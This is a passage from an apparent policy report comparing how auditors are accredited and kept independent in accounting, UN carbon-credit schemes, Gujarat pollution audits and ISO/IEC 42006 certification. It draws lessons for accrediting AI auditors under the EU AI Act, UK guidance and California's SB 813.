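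Peer review has some evidence in its favour too. Hilary and Lennox counted the public company clients that firms gained and lost in the year after a review. Firms with a clean opinion gained a net 3.5 per cent, and those with a modified or adverse opinion lost a net 6.8 per cent. Hilary and Lennox found no such movement in the year before the opinion, which suggests that clients were not just leaving firms already known to be bad. Clients also reacted only to weaknesses that they could not have noticed themselves.

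So clients learned something new from the verdicts and believed it. Hilary and Lennox point out that this doesn't prove reviewers caught most of the serious faults. The result is also weak evidence about the largest firms. Half the firms in the sample had 25 staff or fewer, and the study left Andersen out because its review ended as the Enron scandal was breaking.

Critics of peer review expected firms to review each other leniently, but an analysis of the research published by LSE reports that reviewers were more likely to give an unfavourable opinion to a direct competitor. The two biases could exist together, but they call for different rules, because a ban on reciprocal reviews would not stop a firm from marking down a rival.

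Peer reviewers also gave each firm an overall verdict, which the PCAOB does not do. Lennox told CFO that he still saw value in the reviews for this reason. An investor reading a PCAOB report learns how many of the inspected audits were deficient but must judge the firm's overall quality alone.

Peer review is still widespread because the 2002 Act covers only the auditors of public companies. The CPA Journal's *Is Peer Review Having a Mid-Life Crisis* (2021) notes that most audit clients are not public companies. According to Henry's *Peer Review*, more than 28,000 firms take part in the AICPA's programme, and at least 52 state and other licensing authorities require it. A national inspectorate for so many firms would be expensive. Henry, an accountant, supports the programme but thinks it must become stricter to survive.

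Before it disbanded, the Public Oversight Board proposed a regulator that would have used its own staff to inspect firms with more than 100 public company clients. Other accounting firms would have reviewed firms with fewer clients, but the regulator would have chosen the reviewers, paid them and received their reports. This would have kept the peers' expertise while ending the reviewed firm's power to choose its reviewer. Congress gave all the inspections to the PCAOB instead.

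### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB still inspects firms, but it has less money and less independence than it had two years ago. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members, whom it has been able to dismiss at will since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling. It has also cut the PCAOB's budget and required large staff reductions. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, describes these changes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

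Kramer doubts that the Big Four's audits improved as much as the latest rates suggest. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the 2025 rate would have been about 17 per cent, not 8. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 per cent to 5 in one year, and Kramer puts the probability of a fall that large by chance at 1 in 6,000. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks the dates differ most likely because some firms challenged the draft findings and the PCAOB's members intervened.

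Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps drafts and appeals secret. The calculation rules out luck but not a change in which audits the inspectors picked. Flook adds that preliminary findings had already pointed to an improvement in 2025, before most of the new members took office. But in a survey of audit regulators around the world, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2025 (Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). Regulators define findings differently, so the comparison supports Kramer's doubts only weakly.

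Personal ties are a problem here as well. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' requests for review, all used to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer wants both bodies to confirm that these officials recused themselves from the firm's report. Under the older scheme, the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board also had such ties, having been an Andersen partner until 1981.

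The PCAOB plans to change its inspections. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to judge whether a firm's whole system of quality control consistently produces good audits, instead of concentrating on faults in single audits (Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). An advisory group of outsiders has been discussing the details since May. The change would make inspections more like the peer reviews done before 2002, which Andersen's system of quality control passed. Inspectors would still be independent of the firms and could still open audits that are the subject of lawsuits. How much the change would weaken inspections depends on how many audit files the inspectors continue to read.

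## Environmental auditors: UN accreditation and an experiment in Gujarat

The United Nations accredits private firms to check projects that earn carbon credits, and between 2008 and 2010 it suspended three of the major firms. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator already certified pollution auditors. When researchers changed who chose and paid them, the auditors' false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

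### What carbon auditors check

The UN scheme began as the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A project that cuts greenhouse gas emissions in a developing country, such as a wind farm that replaces coal power, earns a credit for each tonne it avoids. Richer countries can buy the credits and count them towards their own targets.

Before the project starts, a private auditor validates the plan, which includes checking whether the project is "additional", meaning that it would not go ahead without the income from credits. If the owner would have built the wind farm anyway, the credits let a richer country emit more without any extra cut in emissions to make up for it. Once the wind farm is running, an auditor verifies how much it has cut emissions, and the UN issues credits for that amount.

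The project's owner hires and pays the auditor. Customers usually provide some check on a bad product, but an inflated credit counts towards a buyer's target as much as a sound one, so neither the seller nor the buyer has much reason to complain about a lenient auditor.

### How the UN accredits the auditors

An assessment team examines each firm that applies for accreditation by the CDM Executive Board, which runs the scheme. An accreditation panel then makes a recommendation based on the team's work, the Board decides, and the countries in the Kyoto Protocol formally designate the firm. The panel appoints the assessors, so a firm cannot pick its own examiner the way American accounting firms once could.

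The assessors visit the firm's offices and can read a sample of its project files. GANHRI's committee does neither when it reviews human rights institutions. The firm pays for the visit, including a business-class air fare for each assessor, according to the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009). The panel considered this expense small compared with the cost of meeting the standard.

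In 2009 accreditation lasted three years and covered named sectors, such as waste disposal. By 2022 the rules also required at least one assessment of a firm's performance every 20 months, according to *Revision of CDM Accreditation Procedure* (2022) by the UN's climate change body, UNFCCC. The Board can order a spot check if something looks wrong, and can suspend a firm or withdraw its accreditation.

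In September 2009 the scheme had 27 accredited firms. They served more than 5,000 projects that had registered or were seeking registration, according to the *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2009).

### The suspensions of 2008 to 2010

The first major firm to temporarily lose its accreditation was Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian company that had validated close to half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009). Assessors spot-checked its Oslo office in early November 2008 and reviewed a sample of projects. According to the CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV*, the firm could not show that the named experts on a project's industry had contributed to the work, and someone without the right qualifications had approved one verification. DNV also had no fixed schedule for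 its internal audits.

DNV replied that its own procedures did not require some of the missing records, and it sent others after the visit. The Board still suspended DNV on 28 November, according to a Nature News report quoted in Opinion Dominion's *Offset disarray* (2008). It reinstated DNV about 11 weeks later, in February 2009.

The Board next suspended the British arm of SGS, a group that had verified almost half of the emission cuts registered under the CDM (Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009)). It had ordered a spot check because documents SGS had submitted about one project appeared to contradict one another. The CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* lists six faults, including that SGS's internal reviewers had missed the contradictions and that the firm had judged some staff competent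 on anecdotal evidence. The suspension began on 11 September 2009 and ended at a Board meeting that closed on 4 December, according to the research institute IISD (2009).

The case of the German firm TÜV SÜD was more serious. Assessors looked at projects that the firm had withdrawn and concluded that it had given some a positive opinion despite its own doubts about whether they were additional. In *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension*, dated 26 March 2010, the CDM Executive Board says this cast doubt on the firm's ability to give a sound opinion free of "undue pressure". The Board does not say where the pressure might have come from, but the client hires the auditor and has the most to lose from a negative opinion. The firm had six months to correct its faults or lose its accreditation. Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* reports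 that the Board also refused to renew the accreditation of another auditor, KEMCO, and confirmed that of TÜV NORD, which had passed a spot check.

The findings against DNV and SGS mostly concern poor records and weak internal checks. They do not establish that either firm approved a bad project, and the Board did not think SGS's contradictory documents had affected the credits already issued.

In March 2009 the Board re-accredited all three firms for three years, saying that they had passed on-site assessments. It suspended SGS less than six months later and TÜV SÜD a year later. The assessments had probably missed the two firms' faults, though the faults may have been new. Both suspensions arose from problems found in particular projects, which is a good reason for an accreditor to keep reading a firm's finished work after approving it.

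Suspension also hurt the auditors' clients. While DNV was suspended, it could not apply to register projects or request credits for them, according to Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*. The CDM Accreditation Panel thought some such harm was inevitable. In late 2008 some sectors had three accredited firms or fewer, so their clients had few alternatives. By September 2009 the Board had accredited enough firms that it could suspend one or two and still leave clients enough to choose from. The panel also recommended partial suspensions and other, milder sanctions. An accreditor of AI auditors would probably start with few firms too, and would need sanctions milder than suspension from the beginning.

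### Whether the approved projects were sound

The Board reviewed projects after the auditors had approved them, so its rejections give some indication of the quality of the auditors' work. At the meeting that reinstated DNV, the Board rejected five projects, all audited by DNV, according to River Resource Hub's *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*. The same campaigners put DNV's share of all submitted projects at a third. If every project had been equally likely to be rejected, the chance of all five being DNV's would have been about 1 in 240, or about 1 in 32 if DNV's share was nearly half, as SWZ Maritime reported. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the Board may have been checking DNV's projects especially closely that winter.

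The environmental group WWF graded the major auditors in 2009 and failed all of them, giving SGS an E, according to International Rivers' *UN Suspends Another CDM Auditor*. International Rivers was campaigning against the scheme's failings, and the grades do not measure how many of the projects each auditor approved were unsound.

The number of rejections, like the human rights compliance figures, does not measure how accurate the auditors were. Measuring accuracy requires re-examining a random sample, as the researchers in Gujarat did for pollution readings.

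### Why project owners still hire the auditor

In September 2009 the CDM Accreditation Panel considered having the Board hire the auditors instead of the project owners. It accepted that this would remove the temptation to please the client, but it had several objections:

- auditors could not plan their staffing without knowing how much work they would get;
- the Board might give a project to an auditor that lacked the staff or had a conflict of interest;
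- auditors might dispute how the Board shared out the work;
- the Board might be legally liable for an auditor's mistakes;
- someone would have to work out how to pay the auditors.

The panel recommended leaving the hiring to project owners and tightening the accreditation standard instead. Most of its objections are practical. The Gujarat trial, which began that same year, produced workable answers to several of them, but the question of legal liability is harder.

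The panel also considered banning accredited firms from developing or financing carbon projects. It preferred a narrower rule that would stop a firm from auditing a client for whom it had done other work, because a complete ban would exclude firms with useful experience.

### The successor scheme under the Paris Agreement

The CDM's successor operates under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, which is unrelated to the Paris Principles for human rights institutions. The new scheme took over most of the CDM's accreditation requirements, according to the UNFCCC's 2023 draft *Article 6.4 mechanism accreditation*.

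The cover note to the 2025 draft of UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 accreditation* summarises the stricter impartiality rules that the scheme's experts proposed after assessing 17 applicants. The final version, which took effect on 10 October 2025, forbids auditors to develop, finance or advise on any carbon project, inside or outside this scheme. The ban also covers related bodies, such as companies with the same owners, so it is much closer to the complete ban that the panel declined to recommend in 2009.

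Staff must also have had no professional relationship with a project's participants in the previous two years, other than independent assessments. Each auditing firm must have an impartiality committee chaired by someone from outside the firm. The committee can read any audit file, and if managers ignore its advice, it must tell the scheme's Supervisory Body within seven days.

The client still signs the contract and pays the fee. The UNFCCC's standard forbids contracts that make payment depend on the auditor's opinion. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a disappointed client can still hire another auditor for its next project. The standard also requires auditors to analyse the risk of depending on a few clients, so the firm itself judges how far its income might influence it.

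### How Gujarat's pollution audits worked

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor makes three visits of about a day each, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that look strong on paper. The regulator certifies the audit teams and must recertify them every two years. Each team has four members with relevant degrees and can audit no more than 15 factories a year. An audit firm cannot audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify it for an inaccurate report.

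Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the researchers changed

With the regulator's help, the researchers enrolled 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. At random, they put 233 into a reformed system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

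1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

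The trial dealt with the problem of capacity by assigning each audit firm work in proportion to its number of certified teams. More firms volunteered than the trial needed. The engineering colleges that checked the firms' work were also certified auditors, but they worked with a different class of factory and so did not compete with the firms. Their checks were a kind of peer review, but the colleges repeated the measurements, which American accounting firms did not do when they reviewed one another's audits.

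### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked factories under the usual system. Auditors there had reported nearly 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but in the back-checks 56 per cent were. This gap was 29 percentage points under the usual system and about 5 under the reform.

Under the usual system, auditors misreported particulates, the soot and dust from factory boilers. Most of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough for the factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

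| Particulate readings just under the limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Some of the gap could have arisen without dishonest auditors, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, while the back-checks were a surprise. However, factories in the reformed system also knew the audit dates, and the gap there was much smaller.

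Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at factories in the reformed system than at factories that had hired them directly, so better auditors cannot explain the whole result. The evidence is weaker when Duflo and colleagues use only the readings they could compare with a back-check, because there are far fewer of those.

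About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the usual system, and it roughly halves if the researchers cap the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

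Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### What the trial can say about accreditation

All the auditors in the trial were certified by the regulator, and certification was not enough to produce honest reports while factories hired the auditors. But the trial did not compare certified auditors with uncertified ones, so it does not show that certification was useless. The usual system might have been worse without it, and auditors' fear of losing it may have helped the reform work.

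The trial also cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed system got the whole package. One hint is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Another is that auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at factories under the usual system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. But the researchers did not randomise either factor.

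Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses which one to hire, lenient auditors will still get more work. If auditors are assigned at random but paid too little, they may skip the measurements. And if nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial did not test it.

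It also lasted only two years. The back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors, as the researchers acknowledge.

The carbon market and Gujarat both had qualified auditors, published requirements and a way to remove firms that broke them. In both, an auditor that displeased a client risked losing that client's business. Accreditation can remove an incompetent firm, but it does not change what the remaining firms must do to win work. It may even make the problem less visible, because a client can choose the most lenient firm on the list and still truthfully say that an accredited auditor approved its work.

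American accounting has the same gap, since a fee funds the PCAOB but companies still choose their own auditors. Pooled funding for AI audits would likewise solve only part of the problem if AI companies still chose theirs.

Two features of the Gujarat trial would be hard to copy in AI. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment ten days later, but an AI company may have changed its model by then, and evaluators do not yet agree on how to run many of the tests. An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a company works, so assigning a new one every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits, such as those of company accounts. A longer assignment gives the auditor more time to grow close to the company, but the company still could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome report.

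## Certification bodies and the international standard for auditing AI management

National accreditation bodies already accredit firms that certify how companies manage AI, and these bodies evaluate one another. An international standard for such certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, has existed since July 2025. It covers audits of how a company manages AI, so a certifier could meet all of it without being able to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

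### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose a London company wants to show its customers that it manages AI responsibly. It hires BSI, a certification body, to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. If the company passes, BSI gives it a certificate. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, assesses whether BSI is fit to do such audits. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate UKAS.

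They do this through the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), a regional group whose members have signed a mutual recognition arrangement. Under it, each member treats the others' accreditations as equal to its own, so testing or certification done in one country should not need repeating in another. EA must also pass a peer evaluation every four years, according to European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*.

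Mutual recognition gives the evaluators a reason to be strict. If UKAS accredits a careless certifier, people in the evaluators' countries may rely on its certificates. Human rights institutions have less at stake when another institution gets an undeserved A. But accreditation bodies also know that their peers will evaluate them in turn, which could make them lenient.

### How accreditation bodies evaluate one another

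According to UKAS, 11 experts spent a week in November 2024 assessing its staff's competence and how well it followed its policies. This was one of 16 evaluations that EA scheduled for that year (European Accreditation, *EA Report to IAF ILAC and REGIONS January 2025*, 2025).

The international rules for such evaluations date from 2004. The latest edition, IAF/ILAC (2025), becomes mandatory in March 2027. It bars people from evaluating an accreditation body they have worked for or advised in the previous three years. Most of the team should be new since the last full evaluation, and the same person should not lead twice in a row. Evaluators start as supervised trainees and need experience of at least four evaluations before they can lead one. Every accreditation body must supply its fair share of evaluators.

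The accreditation body sends the team a self-assessment and its documents at least three months ahead. On site, the team interviews staff and reads a sample of files from each type of accreditation. The rules stress checking how the body chose its assessors, including whether their expertise matched the work of the firm they assessed.

The team also watches the accreditation body at work, which is called witnessing. For UKAS, this could mean accompanying its assessors to a certification body such as BSI. Each evaluation must include witnessing for at least half the accreditation standards that the body uses, and two successive evaluations must cover them all.

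Witnessing has limits, however. For certification, evaluators should watch only the assessment at the certifier's office, so they don't have to see the certifier audit a company. The accreditation body also draws up the list of assessments that evaluators can choose from. The team leader sets the criteria for the list, but the body could still leave out assessments by its weakest assessors. American accounting inspectors, by contrast, pick the audits themselves.

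The team presents its findings before it leaves. The accreditation body must then work out the cause and extent of each fault and send evidence that the fault has been corrected. UKAS says its faults were few and minor, and mainly concerned how it presents the scopes of its accreditations. The team promised to recommend continued recognition once it had seen evidence of the corrections.

A separate group reviews the team's report before the regional group's decision-makers consider it. Neither the evaluators nor the accreditation body's staff may take part in the decision. The whole process should take no more than six months from the first visit. The decision-makers can:

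- approve the body until its next evaluation, four years after the last;
- approve it with conditions, such as an earlier re-evaluation;
- defer approval until it provides evidence or has another visit;
- suspend it for up to six months;
- withdraw its recognition.

Suspension or withdrawal can apply to only one type of accreditation. An accreditation body could, for example, lose recognition for its work on certifiers but keep it for laboratories. The body can appeal the decision. A suspended body may have to tell every firm it has accredited, and those firms' customers may then doubt their certificates too.

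UKAS kept its recognition, and its next evaluation is due in November 2028. According to its *International recognition and the global accreditation network*, UKAS has published EA's decision letter and the report's executive summary. The international rules keep the full reports confidential, though an evaluated body can ask for its report to be shared with particular outsiders, but not with the public. GANHRI publishes its reasons, which makes its decisions much easier for outsiders to follow. An accreditor of AI auditors could adopt the accreditation bodies' practice of witnessing and GANHRI's practice of publishing its reasons.

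### One international body since January 2026

Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) linked the regional groups worldwide. ILAC dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection, and IAF mainly with certification. They agreed in 2019 to form a single body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which took over on 1 January 2026 (Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026)).

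The merger changes little about how the evaluations work. The regional groups continue to support them, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), and existing accreditations remain valid. Procedures that the Asia-Pacific group, APAC (2026), issued in February still refer to the old rulebook for the criteria that team leaders must meet, even though the organizations that published it have merged.

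The new body had 126 accreditation bodies as full members in January, but Germany's, DAkkS, was not yet among them. DAkkS attended meetings as an observer while EA sought amendments to the new body's statutes. DAkkS joined in September (Global ACI (2026)).

The new body has also paused the launch of its mark for certificates. It had planned to introduce it in each country once the mark was registered there, but members decided in April that this could cause confusion and put some certifiers at a competitive disadvantage, according to UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark*. The old marks should remain in use until about January 2029.

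The most useful result for anyone writing rules on AI auditors is a model clause for laws and contracts. It requires an assessment from a body whose accreditor has signed the worldwide arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Legislators who used it would not have to build an accreditation system, but they would have to name a standard that fits the work.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

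An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what such a system should contain. ISO/IEC 42006, published on 7 July 2025, covers the bodies that certify these systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

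The standard's impartiality rules mainly concern consulting. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if it sticks to generic, publicly available information. It must have insurance, or an alternative arrangement, that covers it in proportion to its clients' turnover. It may not outsource the work to another organisation, though it can engage individual outside auditors.

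The general standard also requires certifiers to examine their sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise their judgement. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, the same arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

The competence rules are more specific. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection;
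- at least one year's experience related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management;
- recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten audit days or three audits.

The team as a whole must also understand machine learning, bias, data quality and the assessment of AI's effects on people. If there are signs that an AI system has seriously harmed someone, the team must be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed. The people who review audit reports and hear appeals need much the same qualifications as the auditors.

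Few people had audited AI management when ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. The leader of an audit team normally needs experience of three audits under the standard, but until the end of 2027, three audits of information security management are accepted instead. This is a sensible way to start a new profession, but it means a newly accredited certifier may have team leaders who have never taken part in an AI audit.

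The standard covers how long audits should take, when auditors can work remotely, and how to check on a company after it is certified. Its rule on secrecy is particularly relevant to AI companies. Before the audit, the certifier must ask which information the company will withhold, including source code and raw data. If it cannot audit the management system properly without that information, it must tell the company that the audit cannot go ahead until access is granted. This stops a certifier from accepting poor access and issuing a certificate anyway, though much still depends on the certifier's own judgement of what it needs to see.

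### Who uses the standard, and the option of peer assessment

India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* is a checklist of the clauses in ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1. The applicant states which of its documents covers each clause, and the board's assessors record whether it complies.

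Several other accreditation bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 work. According to BSI (2026), BSI was the first certifier to get accreditation from all three of UKAS, the American body ANAB and the Dutch body RvA. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that Canada's Standards Council accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory. These accreditations do not by themselves show that the four bodies apply ISO/IEC 42006, because an accreditor can assess a certifier of AI management against the general standard alone.

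Under a note in its opening clause, ISO/IEC 42006 can be used as "a criteria document for accreditation or peer assessment". AI certifiers could therefore assess one another against it without an accreditation body, much as human rights institutions assess one another against the Paris Principles. They could not issue each other certificates, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certifier to certify another certifier's work of this kind. They would also have to decide who reviews whom, who makes the decision, and what happens to a certifier that fails, because ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover these matters.

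### Why the standard does not cover testing frontier models

An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42001 might check that an AI company has a procedure for testing new models before release, that someone is responsible for it, and that the company keeps records of the results. The auditor does not have to run the tests. Sartoretto explains that the standard applies to a company's policies, roles and risk controls rather than to a single tool. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

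Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 does not show that a body can find out whether a frontier model could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon, because the competence rules do not require auditors to have tested for this. A team that is excellent at such tests might fail to qualify because its members have never audited a management system.

Other standards in the worldwide arrangement come closer to the work of AI evaluators:

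| Standard | Bodies it covers | Nearest AI audit work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Testing a model's abilities and safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining a system and judging whether it meets requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Checking a company's particular claims, such as the computing power used in training |

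The laboratory standard is the best match for tests of dangerous abilities. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid and its results reliable. AI evaluators would find this hard to meet, since they do not yet agree on many of their methods. The inspection standard leaves more room for professional judgement, so it may suit them better at first. None of the three standards was written for AI, so an accreditor would have to add requirements on matters such as access to unreleased models.

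ISO/IEC 42006 also does not cover the tools that auditors use, an omission that matters more as auditors hand work to AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the standard regulates who controls the auditor but does not address whether the auditor's AI shares a model family with the system under audit, or whether the company could have altered the logs it supplies.

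Shared models matter because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that an AI system and the AI auditing it each miss one fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one fault in a hundred. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. With that degree of overlap, both would miss about five faults in a hundred.

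They also estimate how many faults various kinds of audit would catch, but those estimates depend on values they chose rather than measured. The basic point, that an auditor with no financial tie to a company could still share its blind spots, does not depend on the estimates. An accreditor could check for shared blind spots by asking which models the auditor uses.

### How the EU approves assessors of high-risk AI

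The EU AI Act relies on government designation, as California's new law does, but accreditation can inform the designation. Under the Act as passed in 2024, a body that wants to assess high-risk AI systems applies to an authority in its own member state. The authority checks the body's competence and its independence from the companies it would assess and their competitors. The state may assign these checks to its national accreditation body.

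If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the applicant becomes a "notified body" and can start work.

Most high-risk AI systems will never go to a notified body. A company that sells software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers assesses its own system. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need a notified body, and usually only when the company has not fully followed the official European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing approval procedure for the product, which often does involve a notified body.

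When a company needs a notified body, it can usually choose which one to hire. Ghanem and Al-Bander nevertheless give this procedure their top grade for auditor independence, which they reserve for auditors that someone other than the company appoints and pays. By their definitions, the procedure belongs one grade lower, with outside firms paid by the company they audit.

The EU has also delayed the requirements for the systems themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in June 2026, moved the date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies therefore have little legal reason to hire a notified body for AI before those dates.

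Notified bodies have no role in the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which cover the most capable systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises those models. An evaluator such as METR could not become a notified body for testing frontier models, because the Act creates no such category.

### The UK's choice to begin with individuals

The UK has no comparable system of approval. In 2025 its government published a roadmap for professionalising third-party AI assurance, the British term for audits and similar checks. The government considered accrediting assurance firms and certifying their methods, but judged both premature while technical standards were still developing. It plans to start with the people who do the work, by bringing together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a skills framework. Registration or certification of individual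 professionals could follow.

This order is reasonable if nobody can yet write a good test for firms, but a code for individuals does not change who hires the firms they work for.

The government's guidance for its own AI projects is also vague about independence. Its risk management toolkit of September 2026 suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander object that the toolkit does not specify how independent they must be. Colleagues on another team who report to the same manager could qualify.

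## American laws and the White House accord on AI auditors

California will designate expert AI auditors and keep a register of everyone who sells certain AI audits, but neither of its two new laws requires a company to hire an auditor. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit from 2028, but has not named anyone to approve the auditors. Six companies have promised the White House to each hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and each can choose its own.

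### California's test for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. The enacted text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), is under 1,700 words and leaves most of the detail to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology. The agency must publish its criteria and its procedures for application, suspension and removal by 1 January 2028. The law sets no date for the first designation.

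Applicants must submit evidence of their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation" and identify suitable methods for doing so;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- is free from the control of the company it assesses, and does not depend on it for operations or management.

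This suits evaluators of AI models better than the Paris Principles, which hardly address technical skill, or ISO/IEC 42006, which does not require auditors to have tested a model. But the law does not specify how much expertise auditors need. It also requires the agency to align its criteria, where practicable, with existing standards for audit and assurance. If the agency relied too heavily on those standards, it might designate auditors who are good at checking procedures but poor at testing models.

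The words "in operation" could also be read narrowly, so that an applicant would not have to show that it can assess a model before release, when an audit can still prevent harm. The agency can require this ability anyway, because the law sets only a minimum.

A designated auditor may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The UN's carbon scheme has a similar rule, and under both, an auditor may still lose its next contract if its report is unwelcome.

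### How California would keep watch

A designation under SB 813 has no expiry date. Starting no sooner than a year after designation, the auditor must send an annual report to the agency and the Legislature. The report summarises the auditor's methods and describes any changes to its application and any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. The auditor may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

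These reports should make it easier to see who funds an auditor, but the auditor writes them itself, and the law does not require anyone to re-examine its finished audits. The agency's procedures for removing auditors must cover false statements in audit reports, inadequate records, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's competence. Some of these faults are hard to find without inspecting the auditor's files, so the agency should include a right to inspect them in its requirements.

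The agency must set up working groups to help write the criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Auditors have no guaranteed seat, although some may qualify as safety experts. The engineers know the systems well, and including competitors makes it harder for one company to shape the rules around its own products. But the engineers will be advising on who is qualified to audit their employers, and all the companies have an interest in lenient auditors.

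### Why a company might volunteer

Under SB 813, no company has to hire a designated auditor or undergo an audit to do business in California. The main legal incentive for an audit is modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A developer could show the court a favourable audit, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never tested for the fault that caused the injury.

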